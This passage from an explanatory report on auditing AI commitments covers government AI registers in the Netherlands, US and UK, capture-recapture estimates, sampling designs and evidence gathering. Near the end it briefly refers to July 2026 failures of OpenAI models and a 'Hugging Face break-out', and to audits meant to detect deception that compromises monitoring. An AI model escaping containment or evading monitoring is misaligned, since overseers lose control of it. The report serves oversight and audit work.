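The 5% is a share of all 433 systems, but the full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, lists only 120 as in use. Most of the rest were experiments (167) or had already ended (141), and many of those might not belong in a public register. Still, 5% of 433 is about 22 systems, so even if all 22 were in use, the register contained fewer than one in five of the systems in use.

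The organisations reported no risk assessment for more than half of the 433 systems. Members of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, drew attention to the report's more worrying finding that a third of the high-risk systems had no assessment either.

The organisations classified most of their own systems as minimal risk. The Court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, said they had an incentive to do so because systems in that class are exempt from some requirements. The survey doesn't show how many organisations acted on that incentive. Finding out would require independently reclassifying a sample of the systems. The count of 433 systems is also self-reported. Some organisations weren't sure whether they were using a system that European law prohibits, so they may well have overlooked some ordinary ones.

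Later searches found more. In a 2025 letter, the minister responsible for RVO, the Dutch enterprise agency, told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that an RVO task force had identified 38 algorithms and published nine of them. Another letter to the Tweede Kamer reports that ministries had promised to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

### The US inventories

US agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI uses since an executive order of December 2020. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) found that nearly half of the agencies it examined had published none, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. In the same year, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories. Two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

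The 2025 inventory is much larger, with 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the growth over 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, because they started from different totals for 2024. The first used an early count of 1,757, but late filings had raised the total to 2,133, the number FedScoop gives. Some of the remaining growth also came from changes in what agencies reported. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started including research projects and that its work had not changed much. An auditor who used these totals to measure AI adoption would greatly overestimate its growth at NASA.

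Systems are also hard to track from year to year because some agencies don't give their entries permanent identifiers. FedScoop notes that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service, appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 inventory. The FBI may have stopped using it, renamed the entry or left it out, and an auditor would have to ask which.

Agencies labelled 445 of the 2025 uses high-impact. They judged another 110 not to be high-impact, although the rules presume that they are. If all 110 were in fact high-impact, a fifth of the high-impact uses would be outside the safety requirements. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across 2024 and 2025 by agency and name, and found that 32 had lost their higher-risk label and eight had gained one. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department.

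Most of these decisions depend on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for what the agency does. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised that the output of AI used to evaluate job applicants usually is not. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that when an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official supplies the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job without being subject to the safeguards.

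OPM's argument is sound if officials review the applications independently. The label then depends on how staff behave, which an auditor can check from how long they spend on each file and how often they depart from the AI's recommendation. The underlying rules give Anex-Ries some support. Under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

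The deadline for meeting the safety requirements was 3 April 2026. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about risk. Outsiders can't tell from an empty field whether the work was done. Around the deadline, FedScoop reported that the Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements, while NASA had not completed an independent review of its single high-impact use. The Department of Veterans Affairs had moved four uses back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

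The Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, had identified no high-impact uses of AI, so anyone calculating its compliance from its own inventory would have had none to check. It had published its first inventory only in March, and its officials told GAO they could not determine why there had been none before. In September the agency's inspector general pointed out that the inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact and that managers disagreed, although the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

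### The UK records

The British equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template and public repository that the government launched in 2021 and later made mandatory across central government. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the Data in government blog, counted 59 records in May 2025. By spring 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an undated and unofficial count, lists 136 from 73 public bodies.

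The government also promised to publish a record, by the end of 2025, for every in-scope tool that departments had identified as of March that year. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government kept this promise. An unknown number of tools could still have had no record, because the promise did not cover tools that departments had overlooked or started using after March, or tools used by the public bodies attached to departments. The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, also allows exemptions, for example where publication would prejudice law enforcement or help people game a process.

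### Checking the list in both directions

Financial auditors test a list of assets in two ways. They pick items from the list and check whether they exist, and they pick items in the warehouse and check whether they are on the list. The same two tests work for AI systems, and each catches errors that the other misses.

To test whether the register is accurate, the auditor starts from an entry and finds the people who run the system. The auditor then checks whether the system exists and uses AI, when it started and stopped, and whether the entry covers one use or several. GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries of the IRS inventory. Nearly 10% of the uses had no status or stage of development, and two systems in operation had no start date. Without a start date, an auditor can't tell which version of a commitment applied at launch.

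The other test starts from traces that a system leaves even if nobody registered it. Payments are the most useful trace, because by June 2025 about 80% of the uses in the IRS inventory involved a contract. But IRS procurement officials warned GAO that contracts often describe the result the agency wants and never mention AI. FedScoop links the Small Business Administration's missing pilot to a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir. The contract's title was "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", which a search for "artificial intelligence" would not find. The auditor should also search for the names of AI suppliers and for words such as "scoring", "matching" and "detection".

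Auditors can find further leads in security approvals, privacy assessments, network logs of traffic to AI services, complaints from the public and interviews. Officials told GAO, for example, that IRS criminal investigators had several AI tools for gathering online information, none of which were in the inventory. Officials responsible for missing systems said they knew about the agency's AI rules but had not realised that they applied to AI under contract.

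Some systems are registered late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool for spotting possible insider threats, but the tool only entered the inventory in June 2025. An auditor reviewing 2023 should therefore also check later registers for systems from that year.

A register can be incomplete even when its number of entries matches the number required. In 2025 the Dutch justice and asylum ministries told the House of Representatives that they were obliged to publish 32 algorithms and AI systems and had published 32. But 18 of those came from a lower category with no publication requirement, so the register contained only 14 of the 32 required entries (44%).

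### Estimating how many are still missing

Even after both tests, some systems will remain unknown. An auditor can estimate how many with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked. The auditor uses two lists of systems in place of the two catches.

The example ministry has 400 systems on its register, all of which prove to be real. Without looking at the register, the auditor searches the ministry's invoices and finds 150 systems. Of these, 120 are on the register and 30 are not, which brings the number of known systems to 430.

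The register contains 120 of the 150 systems found through invoices, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all the ministry's systems, then 400 is 80% of the total, and the total is 500. With n₁ systems on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both, the estimate is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 400 × 150 / 120 = 500

About 70 systems are then on neither list:

| | Found through invoices | Not found through invoices |
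|---|---|---|
| On the register | 120 | 280 |
| Not on the register | 30 | about 70 (280 × 30 / 120) |

Chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% interval of about 33 systems in either direction. The larger uncertainty comes from assuming that a system's chance of being on the register is unrelated to its chance of appearing in the invoices.

Suppose that staff in the ministry's local offices also use 100 free AI tools, which produce no invoices and which nobody thinks to register. The true total is now 600, but the auditor still finds 400, 150 and 120, and still estimates 500. The estimate is too low because systems missing from one list tend to be missing from the other, so the overlap makes the register look more complete than it is.

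The auditor can work out how much a weaker link of this kind would matter. Let θ be the odds that a registered system turns up in the invoices, divided by the same odds for an unregistered one. If x is the number of systems on neither list, then:

θ = (120 / 280) / (30 / x) = x / 70, so x = 70θ

If the lists are independent, θ is 1 and the total is 500. If θ is 2, 140 systems are unseen and the total is 570. If θ is 3, the total is 640. The auditor can't calculate θ from the two lists, because that would require knowing x, and so has to choose a plausible range for θ and explain the choice.

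The estimate can also be too high. IRS staff tended to leave out AI that came with a contract, which is the kind an invoice search is best at finding. Systems missing from the register would then be more likely to appear in the invoices, so θ would be below 1 and the estimate would exceed the true total. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If the auditor failed to match ten of the 120 shared systems because their names differed between the two lists, the estimate would rise to 400 × 150 / 110, or about 545. Register entries for systems that don't exist can inflate it too, so the auditor should check the entries before doing the calculation.

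A third list, perhaps from network logs, would include some of the free tools and let the auditor test whether pairs of lists are related. The auditor would still miss any system that appears on none of the three lists.

The missing systems can change the compliance rate as well as the count. If high-impact systems are as common among the 70 missing systems as among the 430 known ones, about ten of the missing systems are high-impact. If none of those ten was assessed, the ministry's compliance falls from 80% (48 of 60 high-impact systems) to 69% (48 of 70). If all ten were, it rises to 83% (58 of 70). The lower figure is more believable, since staff who never registered a system are unlikely to have assessed it.

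## Choosing which deployments to examine

The ministry's auditor now has a list of 430 systems and an estimate that about 70 more exist. Examining even one system thoroughly takes a lot of work. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, a 2026 report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), covers 48 risks for a single police algorithm. No ordinary audit team could repeat that 430 times, so the auditor has to choose which systems to examine, and how they choose limits what they can claim afterwards.

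Examining every deployment gives an exact failure rate for the list. This is practical when the group is small or the check is quick, such as confirming that a dated assessment exists. For harder questions, an auditor who tried to cover every deployment would probably end up reading forms instead of looking at systems.

Selecting by risk, which means starting where the auditor expects trouble, usually finds the most failures for the effort. It supports claims such as "at least ten of the 430 systems fail", but not an estimate of the overall failure rate. For example, *Antwoorden Schriftelijke Kamervragen SRV*, a set of written answers to the Dutch parliament, describes the government's checks on pandemic wage subsidies. Employers filed about 230,000 applications to settle their subsidies, and officials used a risk analysis to pick just over 4,000 for investigation. Of the roughly 2,800 investigations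 completed, more than 60% led to a correction or withdrawal. That is about 1,700 faulty applications, or 0.7% of the total, whereas applying the 60% rate to all applications would give 138,000. The true number could be anywhere from 1,700 upwards, because the investigations don't show how many of the other applications were faulty.

In a random sample, every system has a known chance of selection, so the auditor can estimate the rate for the whole list and say how uncertain the estimate is. But the sample can easily miss the system that matters most. A random sample of 59 of the 430 systems would have only a 14% chance of including the fraud system.

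Risk-based and random selection work well together. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) recommends random sampling to reduce the risks of algorithms that select people, for instance for fraud checks. An auditor who picks deployments by risk also relies on a theory about where the problems are, and a random sample can reveal problems that the theory didn't predict.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

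The best-known government audit of this kind, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), selected algorithms by risk. The Court started from an inventory it had made a year earlier by asking ministries what algorithms they used, then added others from press reports, outside research and its own audit teams. According to the Court's full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), it looked for algorithms that had a large impact on citizens or businesses and that it thought most likely to be used improperly. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and technologies, and considered only algorithms in current use.

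The Court tested them against a framework it had published in 2021, which pairs risks with questions. Eight questions cover governance, such as whether anyone regularly monitors the algorithm. Another 24 cover the model and its data, 15 cover privacy, and the rest cover IT management, including who can change the code. The framework has a fifth theme, ethics, which the Court assessed through the questions in the other four.

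For each risk, at least two auditors judged from documents and interviews whether the organisation's safeguard was effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective safeguard meant a high rating unless the context or another measure justified a lower one. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any of the most important elements. The organisations could respond and send more documents before the Court finalised its scores.

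| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result and main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Driving-licence agency | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Passed |
| Fines agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners | Passed |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that need checking | Passed |
| Enterprise agency | Scores applications for pandemic support | Failed: weak IT management |
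| Benefits office | Helps decide applications for housing benefit | Failed: weak IT management |
| Social insurance bank | Helps decide state pension applications | Failed: weak IT management |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed: no bias checks or privacy assessment, weak IT management |
| Migration department | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed: no recorded controls over the supplier, weak IT management |
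| Identity data agency | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed: supplier's algorithm a black box to the agency, no privacy assessment, weak IT management |

None of the six organisations that failed could tell whether only the right staff had access to the algorithm and its data. For three of them this was the main problem, so they might well have passed an audit under a framework that left out IT management. The identity data agency also did not know which variables its supplier's algorithm used, so it could not rule out that the algorithm rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often.

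Six of the nine algorithms failed (67%), but the Court warned that its selection was not representative and could not support general conclusions about the government. It had looked for algorithms that were likely to fail. Even if it had chosen the nine at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 93%. The audit still shows that at least six algorithms with a large impact on the public had serious weaknesses. The three that passed are enough to support the Court's conclusion that responsible use is possible.

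The Court examined only algorithms in current use, which also affected the result. It had first picked a model that the benefits office used from 2013 to 2020 to choose applications for manual checks, but dropped it because the office had stopped using it before the audit began. The Dutch data protection authority had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. Leaving the model out made sense for an audit of current practice, but an audit of whether the government had kept its promises in 2019 would have had to include it.

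### What the Court has done since

The Court has included AI in its annual audits since 2022. It examines three algorithms a year, according to a letter to parliament from the Dutch interior ministry, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that pace, the Court would need 40 years to examine the 120 AI systems that government organisations reported using in 2024.

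The 2026 round included iTrechter, a police system that searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for suspicious patterns. The police at least partly controlled most of its risks, but had not carried out the legally required privacy assessment. A separate report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026), called for improvements to the algorithm that customs officers use to check exports.

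*Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by two of the Court's auditors, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, reports that when they found weak governance, they often found problems in the other areas too. For example, an organisation that didn't monitor an algorithm's performance often couldn't show that it had reduced the risks in the model. One organisation had a small team working through more than fifty unfinished privacy assessments. The auditors also report that organisations greatly improved their privacy records after an audit. This is their impression of their own work, and it concerns organisations they had examined, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the government.

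### When the auditor expects no deviations

Some commitments can tolerate few failures, such as a commitment never to run a high-impact system without a way to switch it off. For these, the auditor can use discovery sampling, which means randomly selecting enough cases that the sample would almost certainly include at least one failure if the failure rate were serious.

Suppose 5% of a very large portfolio fails. Each random case then has a 95% chance of passing, and the chance that all of n cases pass is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 cases:

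0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If the deviation rate were 5% or more, the chance of finding no deviations in a sample of 59 cases would be less than one in 20. An auditor who finds none in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs a sample of 299 cases with no deviations.

Smaller portfolios need somewhat fewer cases, because each clean case leaves fewer unexamined deployments that could contain a deviation. In a portfolio of 430, a rate of 5% or more means at least 22 deviations, and 54 clean cases are enough to rule that out. For the 60 high-impact systems alone, the auditor would need 38 clean cases, so it is usually better to examine all 60.

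The method often fails organisations whose deployments nearly all comply. If 13 of the 430 systems (3%) failed, a sample of 54 would contain no failures only about 17% of the time. A single deviation among 59 cases raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 5% to about 8%. An auditor who wants to allow for one deviation and still claim a rate below 5% should plan for 93 cases from the start, since adding cases after a bad result gives the organisation a second chance to pass.

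The conclusion drawn from a clean sample also depends on how reliably the auditor recognises deviations. If the auditor missed a fifth of them, 59 apparently clean cases would show only that the deviation rate was below about 6%.

### A stratified sample for the ministry

The auditor can't use the impact assessment to estimate a rate across the whole portfolio, because the ministry promised it only for high-impact systems. Suppose the ministry also promised to test every AI system for errors at least once a year. The auditor expects a fair number of failures and wants to know the rate, so a discovery sample would achieve little.

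The auditors divide the list into two groups, or strata. They examine all 60 high-impact systems, where failures could do the most damage, and draw 100 of the other 370 at random. To prevent anyone from influencing the draw, they freeze the list first, then number the systems and use a computer to make the selection. They find failures in 18 of the high-impact systems and 10 of the randomly sampled ones.

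| Group | Systems | Examined | Failed | Each examined system stands for | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 60 | 60 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Other | 370 | 100 | 10 | 3.7 | 37 |
| Total | 430 | 160 | 28 | | 55 |

The estimated failure rate across the portfolio is 55/430, or 12.8%. Simply pooling the examined cases would give 28/160, or 17.5%. That is too high because high-impact systems fail three times as often as the others and make up 38% of the cases examined, but only 14% of the portfolio. The auditor should still publish the 30% failure rate for high-impact systems beside the 12.8%, since most readers will care more about those 60 systems.

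The high-impact group adds no sampling error because the auditor examined all of it. For the other group, the standard error of the estimated number of failures is:

370 × √[(1 − 100/370) × 0.10 × 0.90 / 99] ≈ 9.5

The term in round brackets reduces the error because the auditor has already seen 100 of the 370. Multiplying 9.5 by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 19 failures in either direction, so the total is between 36 and 74, and the rate is between about 8% and 17%. The formula is approximate, and with only ten failures in the sample, a more careful method gives a range for the rate with both ends about one percentage point higher.

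The ministry's own staff decided which systems were high-impact, and they may have missed some. Wrong labels make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because any mislabelled system still had a known chance of selection. The sample can also help to find mislabelled systems. If the auditor judges that five of the 100 are really high-impact, then roughly 18 or 19 of the 370 probably are, and the ministry should have assessed those too.

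### Systems that were never on the list

The 12.8% describes the 430 known systems. The 70 or so systems on neither list had no chance of selection, so the sample gives no direct information about them, however carefully the auditor drew it. The auditor can still work out the two extremes for a total of 500:

- If none of the 70 fails, the rate is 55/500, or 11%.
- If all of them fail, the rate is 125/500, or 25%.

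Sampling error widens this range to about 7% to 29%. A larger random sample would reduce that error but leave the gap between 11% and 25% almost unchanged. At this stage, another week may be better spent looking for more systems than examining the ones already found.

The extremes also depend on the estimate of 70 unseen systems. If there were 140, the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 34%, even before accounting for sampling error.

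Neither extreme is likely. The best available guide to the 70 unseen systems is probably the 30 that the auditor found through invoices, since the ministry had failed to register those too. The auditor could examine all 30 as a separate group. If 40% of them failed and the unseen systems failed at the same rate, about 28 of the 70 would fail and the overall failure rate would be around 17%. This is still a guess, because systems with payment records may differ from those without them.

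As with the impact assessments, the unseen systems probably do worse than the known ones. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that entries in the Dutch Algorithm Register are incomplete and that bought-in algorithms are a blind spot. In the 2022 audit, both organisations that had outsourced their algorithm failed on several counts, but two cases chosen by risk can't establish a pattern.

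### Failures that come in clusters

One fault can affect many deployments at once. After the 2022 audit, the government told the Tweede Kamer that the Dutch benefits office keeps the rules for four benefits in a single computer system. The Court had tested only the rules for housing benefit. Its main criticism concerned control over access, so the other three benefits may well have had the same weakness. An auditor who counts each benefit as a separate deployment could find one failure there or four.

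A random sample of individual deployments remains valid even if deployments share a fault. The 59 clean cases support a failure rate below 5% whether the failures are scattered or all come from one model. A shared fault becomes a problem when the auditor saves time by choosing models at random and examining every deployment of each one.

Suppose the 430 systems ran on 43 models, with ten systems on each. The auditor draws six models at random, examines all 60 systems that use them, and finds no deviations. If a faulty model makes all ten of its systems fail, the auditor has made only six independent observations. Even if 15 of the 43 models were faulty, a random draw of six would include no faulty ones about 6% of the time. The auditor therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 35%, whereas finding no deviations in 60 systems drawn individually at random would have ruled out a rate of 5%.

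Deployments of the same model usually overlap only partly. Statisticians account for this overlap with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of deployments examined per model and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten deployments per model and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 60 deployments provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. Deployments can also be alike because the same people run them. The team with more than fifty unfinished privacy assessments would have produced a cluster of failures even if every algorithm had come from a different supplier.

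When a randomly sampled deployment fails because of a shared model, the auditor should check the other deployments that use that model, which is often quick once the auditor knows what to look for. Any further failures should be listed as findings but kept out of the random sample, because the auditor found them by following a lead and including them would inflate the estimated failure rate.

A count of deployments can also hide how many cases a single fault affects. Dutch inspectors found that since 2018 the probation service had been using Oxrec, an algorithm that predicts reoffending, with the formulas for convicted people and suspects swapped. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the service uses its risk assessment system in about 44,000 cases a year and that judges rely on the results in sentencing. A portfolio audit would count this as one deviation, or two if it treated assessing convicted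 people and assessing suspects as separate uses.

### Cases the auditor is not allowed to see

Suppose the ministry refuses access to five of the 100 randomly drawn systems, perhaps because a supplier claims trade secrecy. Ten of the other 95 fail. If the auditor drops the five from the calculation, they are assuming that those systems fail as often as the rest. Without that assumption, the sample contains between 10 and 15 failures, and the failure rate for the 430 known systems is between 12.8% and 17.1% before accounting for sampling error. The auditor should publish both rates and the reason for each refusal.

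If the organisation refuses access to even one of the 59 cases in a discovery sample, the auditor can't draw the intended conclusion. The missing case could be a deviation, so the upper limit on the deviation rate rises to about 8%. Replacing it with another random case doesn't solve the problem, because an organisation that can reject cases until it likes the sample has in effect chosen the sample.

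Missing evidence may also be a sign of a bad system. The police could not fully show the Court that all the IT behind iTrechter was secure. When members of parliament asked why, the Court replied that some of the software was so old that the police could not always demonstrate normal security practices (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Even if the police hid nothing, the software's age made the system both harder to audit and more likely to be insecure. An auditor who excluded such systems would probably underestimate the failure rate.

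## Collecting evidence after the fact

The ministry's auditor has 160 systems to examine, and some went live years ago. One of the high-impact systems ranks applications for social housing. The ministry gives 3 March 2025 as the date of its impact assessment and 1 April as its launch date. The criterion is that staff completed the assessment before the system went live. Those dates would meet it, but the auditor still has to find out where they came from and whether anyone did the assessment.

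### Four kinds of source

Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's evidence into four kinds. Structural sources describe how an organisation intends to govern itself, and procedural sources record how it puts its policies into practice. Operational sources show how staff work from day to day. Technical sources come from the AI systems and the computers that run them.

| Kind | Examples for the housing system | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
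|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Assessment policy, organisation chart, a manager's signed statement | Who was responsible for the assessment | Whether anybody did it |
| Procedural | The completed form, the email approving it | That a form existed, and probably when | Whether the author studied the system or copied an older form |
| Operational | Interviews, message threads, a walkthrough of each step | How staff did the assessment and what they changed as a result | Whatever staff have forgotten or would rather not mention |
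| Technical | Server logs, saved test results | When the system handled its first real application, and whether staff ran the tests they reported | Whether anyone thought about the results |

The auditor needs the form to date the assessment and the server logs to date the launch. Suppose the logs show that the system began ranking real applications on 24 February, in what the project team called a trial. Unless the promise exempts trials, the assessment came a week late. An auditor who took the launch date from the project plan would have passed the system.

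The least comprehensive review that Homewood and colleagues describe uses only structural sources, so it could hardly show whether even this simple criterion was met. Their middle option adds procedural sources and staff interviews, but it would still miss the February trial unless somebody mentioned it, because only their most comprehensive option includes technical evidence.

Employees may hold back in interviews because they fear retaliation, their pay depends on the company doing well, or they worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. They may also move sensitive conversations to channels the reviewer can't read. But staff sometimes tell a reviewer things they have never told senior managers. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear explanation from management of what staff are free to discuss. The auditor can also ask questions that nobody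 could answer by rereading the form, such as what the team changed in the system because of the assessment.

The auditor can collect the forms for every system that needs one and check a random subset more thoroughly, instead of gathering all four kinds of evidence for 160 systems. Suppose the auditor has dated forms for 48 of the 60 high-impact systems, checks 20 of those forms against logs and interviews, and finds that staff completed three after launch. If the same share of all 48 forms was late, about seven were late, and compliance is 68% instead of 80%. With only 20 checked, the number of late forms could be from 3 to 15, so compliance could be as low as 55%.

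### Evidence that has changed or disappeared

Organisations routinely delete logs to save money and protect privacy. If the ministry keeps server logs for only a year, an auditor who arrives in 2027 can't use them to date a launch in early 2025. Backups, the supplier's usage bills or letters to applicants may still show the date. The lasting remedy is a retention duty, which requires an organisation to keep records for as long as somebody may need to audit them. Anthropic could search its old test runs in July 2026 only because it had kept the transcripts. The ministry could keep a short permanent record of each launch, with the date, the software version and the name of the official who approved it, while still deleting logs that contain personal data. Once the audit begins, the auditor should ask the ministry to suspend routine deletion for every system on the list.

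The reason for a gap in the evidence also matters. If the ministry deleted logs on a schedule that predates the audit, the gap is no sign of bad faith, but deleting them after the audit was announced is suspicious. When a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, that is, to assume the missing evidence would have counted against the company. The scoring rules should specify whether a missing record also scores zero.

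Staff can also backdate a document they wrote or edited after the event. The date typed on a form proves very little, and a file's timestamp can change when somebody copies it. Version histories, old backups and emails with the form attached are better evidence. The contents may also show that a document was backdated, for example if an assessment dated March mentions a colleague who joined in May. For future assessments, the ministry could send a hash of each form to an outside body on the day staff complete it. A matching hash would later prove that the form existed in that exact wording by that day, though not that its contents were true.

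Brundage and colleagues go further and include tamper-evident logs in the most demanding audits. Each entry in such a log typically contains a hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry creates a mismatch that others can detect.

An auditor can establish when staff completed an assessment without access to a retired model, but may need the model to check a test result that the assessment relied on. The organisation should therefore keep the model's weights together with its instructions, filters and tools, since these also affect its behaviour. At the least, it should keep the test questions and the model's answers so that the auditor can score the answers again. Testing the successor model is a poor substitute because the developer may have fixed the fault the auditor is looking for.

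Former staff are often the only people who know why the organisation made a particular decision. The auditor can find their names in approval emails, and the organisation can release them from confidentiality for the audit. They may speak more freely because they no longer fear for their jobs, but some will have a grudge. Their accounts are most useful when they lead the auditor to a document. An organisation that records its reasons at the time of each decision depends much less on anyone's memory.

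### Judging a decision by what people knew at the time

People who know how a decision turned out tend to overestimate how foreseeable the result was. Suppose a newspaper discovers in 2026 that the housing system ranked disabled applicants too low. An auditor who then reads the assessment will notice its single vague sentence about disability and may conclude the author was careless. But assessments of systems that caused no trouble may contain sentences just as vague.

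To guard against this, one member of the audit team can compile a file of what staff knew on 3 March 2025. A colleague who hasn't heard about the outcome then judges the housing assessment from that file, and judges the assessments of several systems that never made the news in the same way. If the colleague rates the housing assessment no worse than the others, the fault probably lies in how the ministry does assessments generally, not with one careless author.

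The file should also list what staff would have known if they had done what the ministry promised. If the ministry promised to test for errors among disabled applicants and nobody ran the test, the staff's ignorance of those errors is no defence.

Hindsight can easily distort the assessment of a criterion that depends on judgement, though it has little effect on one about dates. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. An auditor would have to judge that conclusion from the proxy tests and expert opinions OpenAI had at the time. The failures of other OpenAI models that July don't show that the conclusion was unreasonable.

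### What companies report when someone asks

An outsider with no access can still write to the organisation. In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments or the AI Elections Accord, a February 2024 pledge to combat deceptive AI content in elections. It asked them to explain what they had done to keep each numbered commitment, and set a deadline of 16 January.

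The replies varied in speed and detail. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, answered the same day by pointing to an update it had already published. LG answered almost four weeks later, and a Center employee forwarded its reply as "our first substantive response". Amazon (2025) replied twelve days after the deadline with a general account of its safety work that did not follow the numbering. Google went through the White House commitments in order. It reported continuing red-teaming of its frontier models, but did not list which models it had tested, when, or with what results.

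Inflection, another developer, admitted that eighteen months after signing the White House commitments, it had no formal watermarking system and was still exploring how to involve independent experts in testing its models. Such admissions are more credible than favourable claims because a company has little reason to invent them.

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated the substance and completeness of what companies reported. The Center assumed the companies' claims were truthful and did not check them against outside information, so its ratings measure reporting more than compliance. For instance, it noted that Adobe had not mentioned any content policy for its image generator, Firefly. Adobe may have had such a policy without reporting it, and a company that sent a polished reply may have done very little.

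An audit also has to account for companies that don't respond. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27 companies, and a compliance rate based only on those that replied probably leaves out some of the worst performers. After the 2024 US election, FedScoop found only a handful of companies willing to comment publicly on whether they were keeping to the White House commitments.

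An auditor can get more out of a letter by asking narrower questions. A broad question such as "What have you done about impact assessments?" encourages a long narrative answer. Asking for the assessment date, the launch date and the approving official's name for each of the 60 systems gives the auditor 180 facts to check.

### How much confidence the evidence supports

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for how far readers can rely on an audit of a leading AI developer. The levels describe confidence in the audit's conclusion, so an audit could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

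| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, some internal documents | In three weeks of testing, the auditors found no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, decision records, interviews across several teams | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule for this deployment | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud |
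| 3, high | Years; access to everything, with continuous monitoring | The company carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | The company complied, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

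They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would become achievable within months. They considered level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible without further research.

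Checking whether the ministry completed the assessment before launch calls for a level 2 audit, because at level 1 the auditor largely accepts the organisation's own account. At level 2, auditors assume that the areas they sampled are representative. The random sample of the ministry's systems supports that assumption for the 430 systems on the list, but not for the 70 or so that nobody has found.

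Levels 3 and 4 depend on monitoring activity as it happens, so level 2 is probably the highest an audit can reach for a period that nobody monitored independently. A portfolio audit may need a separate level for each finding, since the auditor might have logs and interviews for the housing system but only a form for a spelling checker.

### Working inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get roughly the access of an employee who does similar work, usually in the developer's own offices. The evaluators can test live systems, question the people who built them and ask for another document when an answer doesn't make sense. Sensitive material can stay on the company's own machines, which reduces the risk of a leak.

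METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 was the first assessment of this kind at a leading developer. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, carried out another at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-out.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | One METR employee | Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist |
| How long | Three weeks | Six days on site, after a plan for two |
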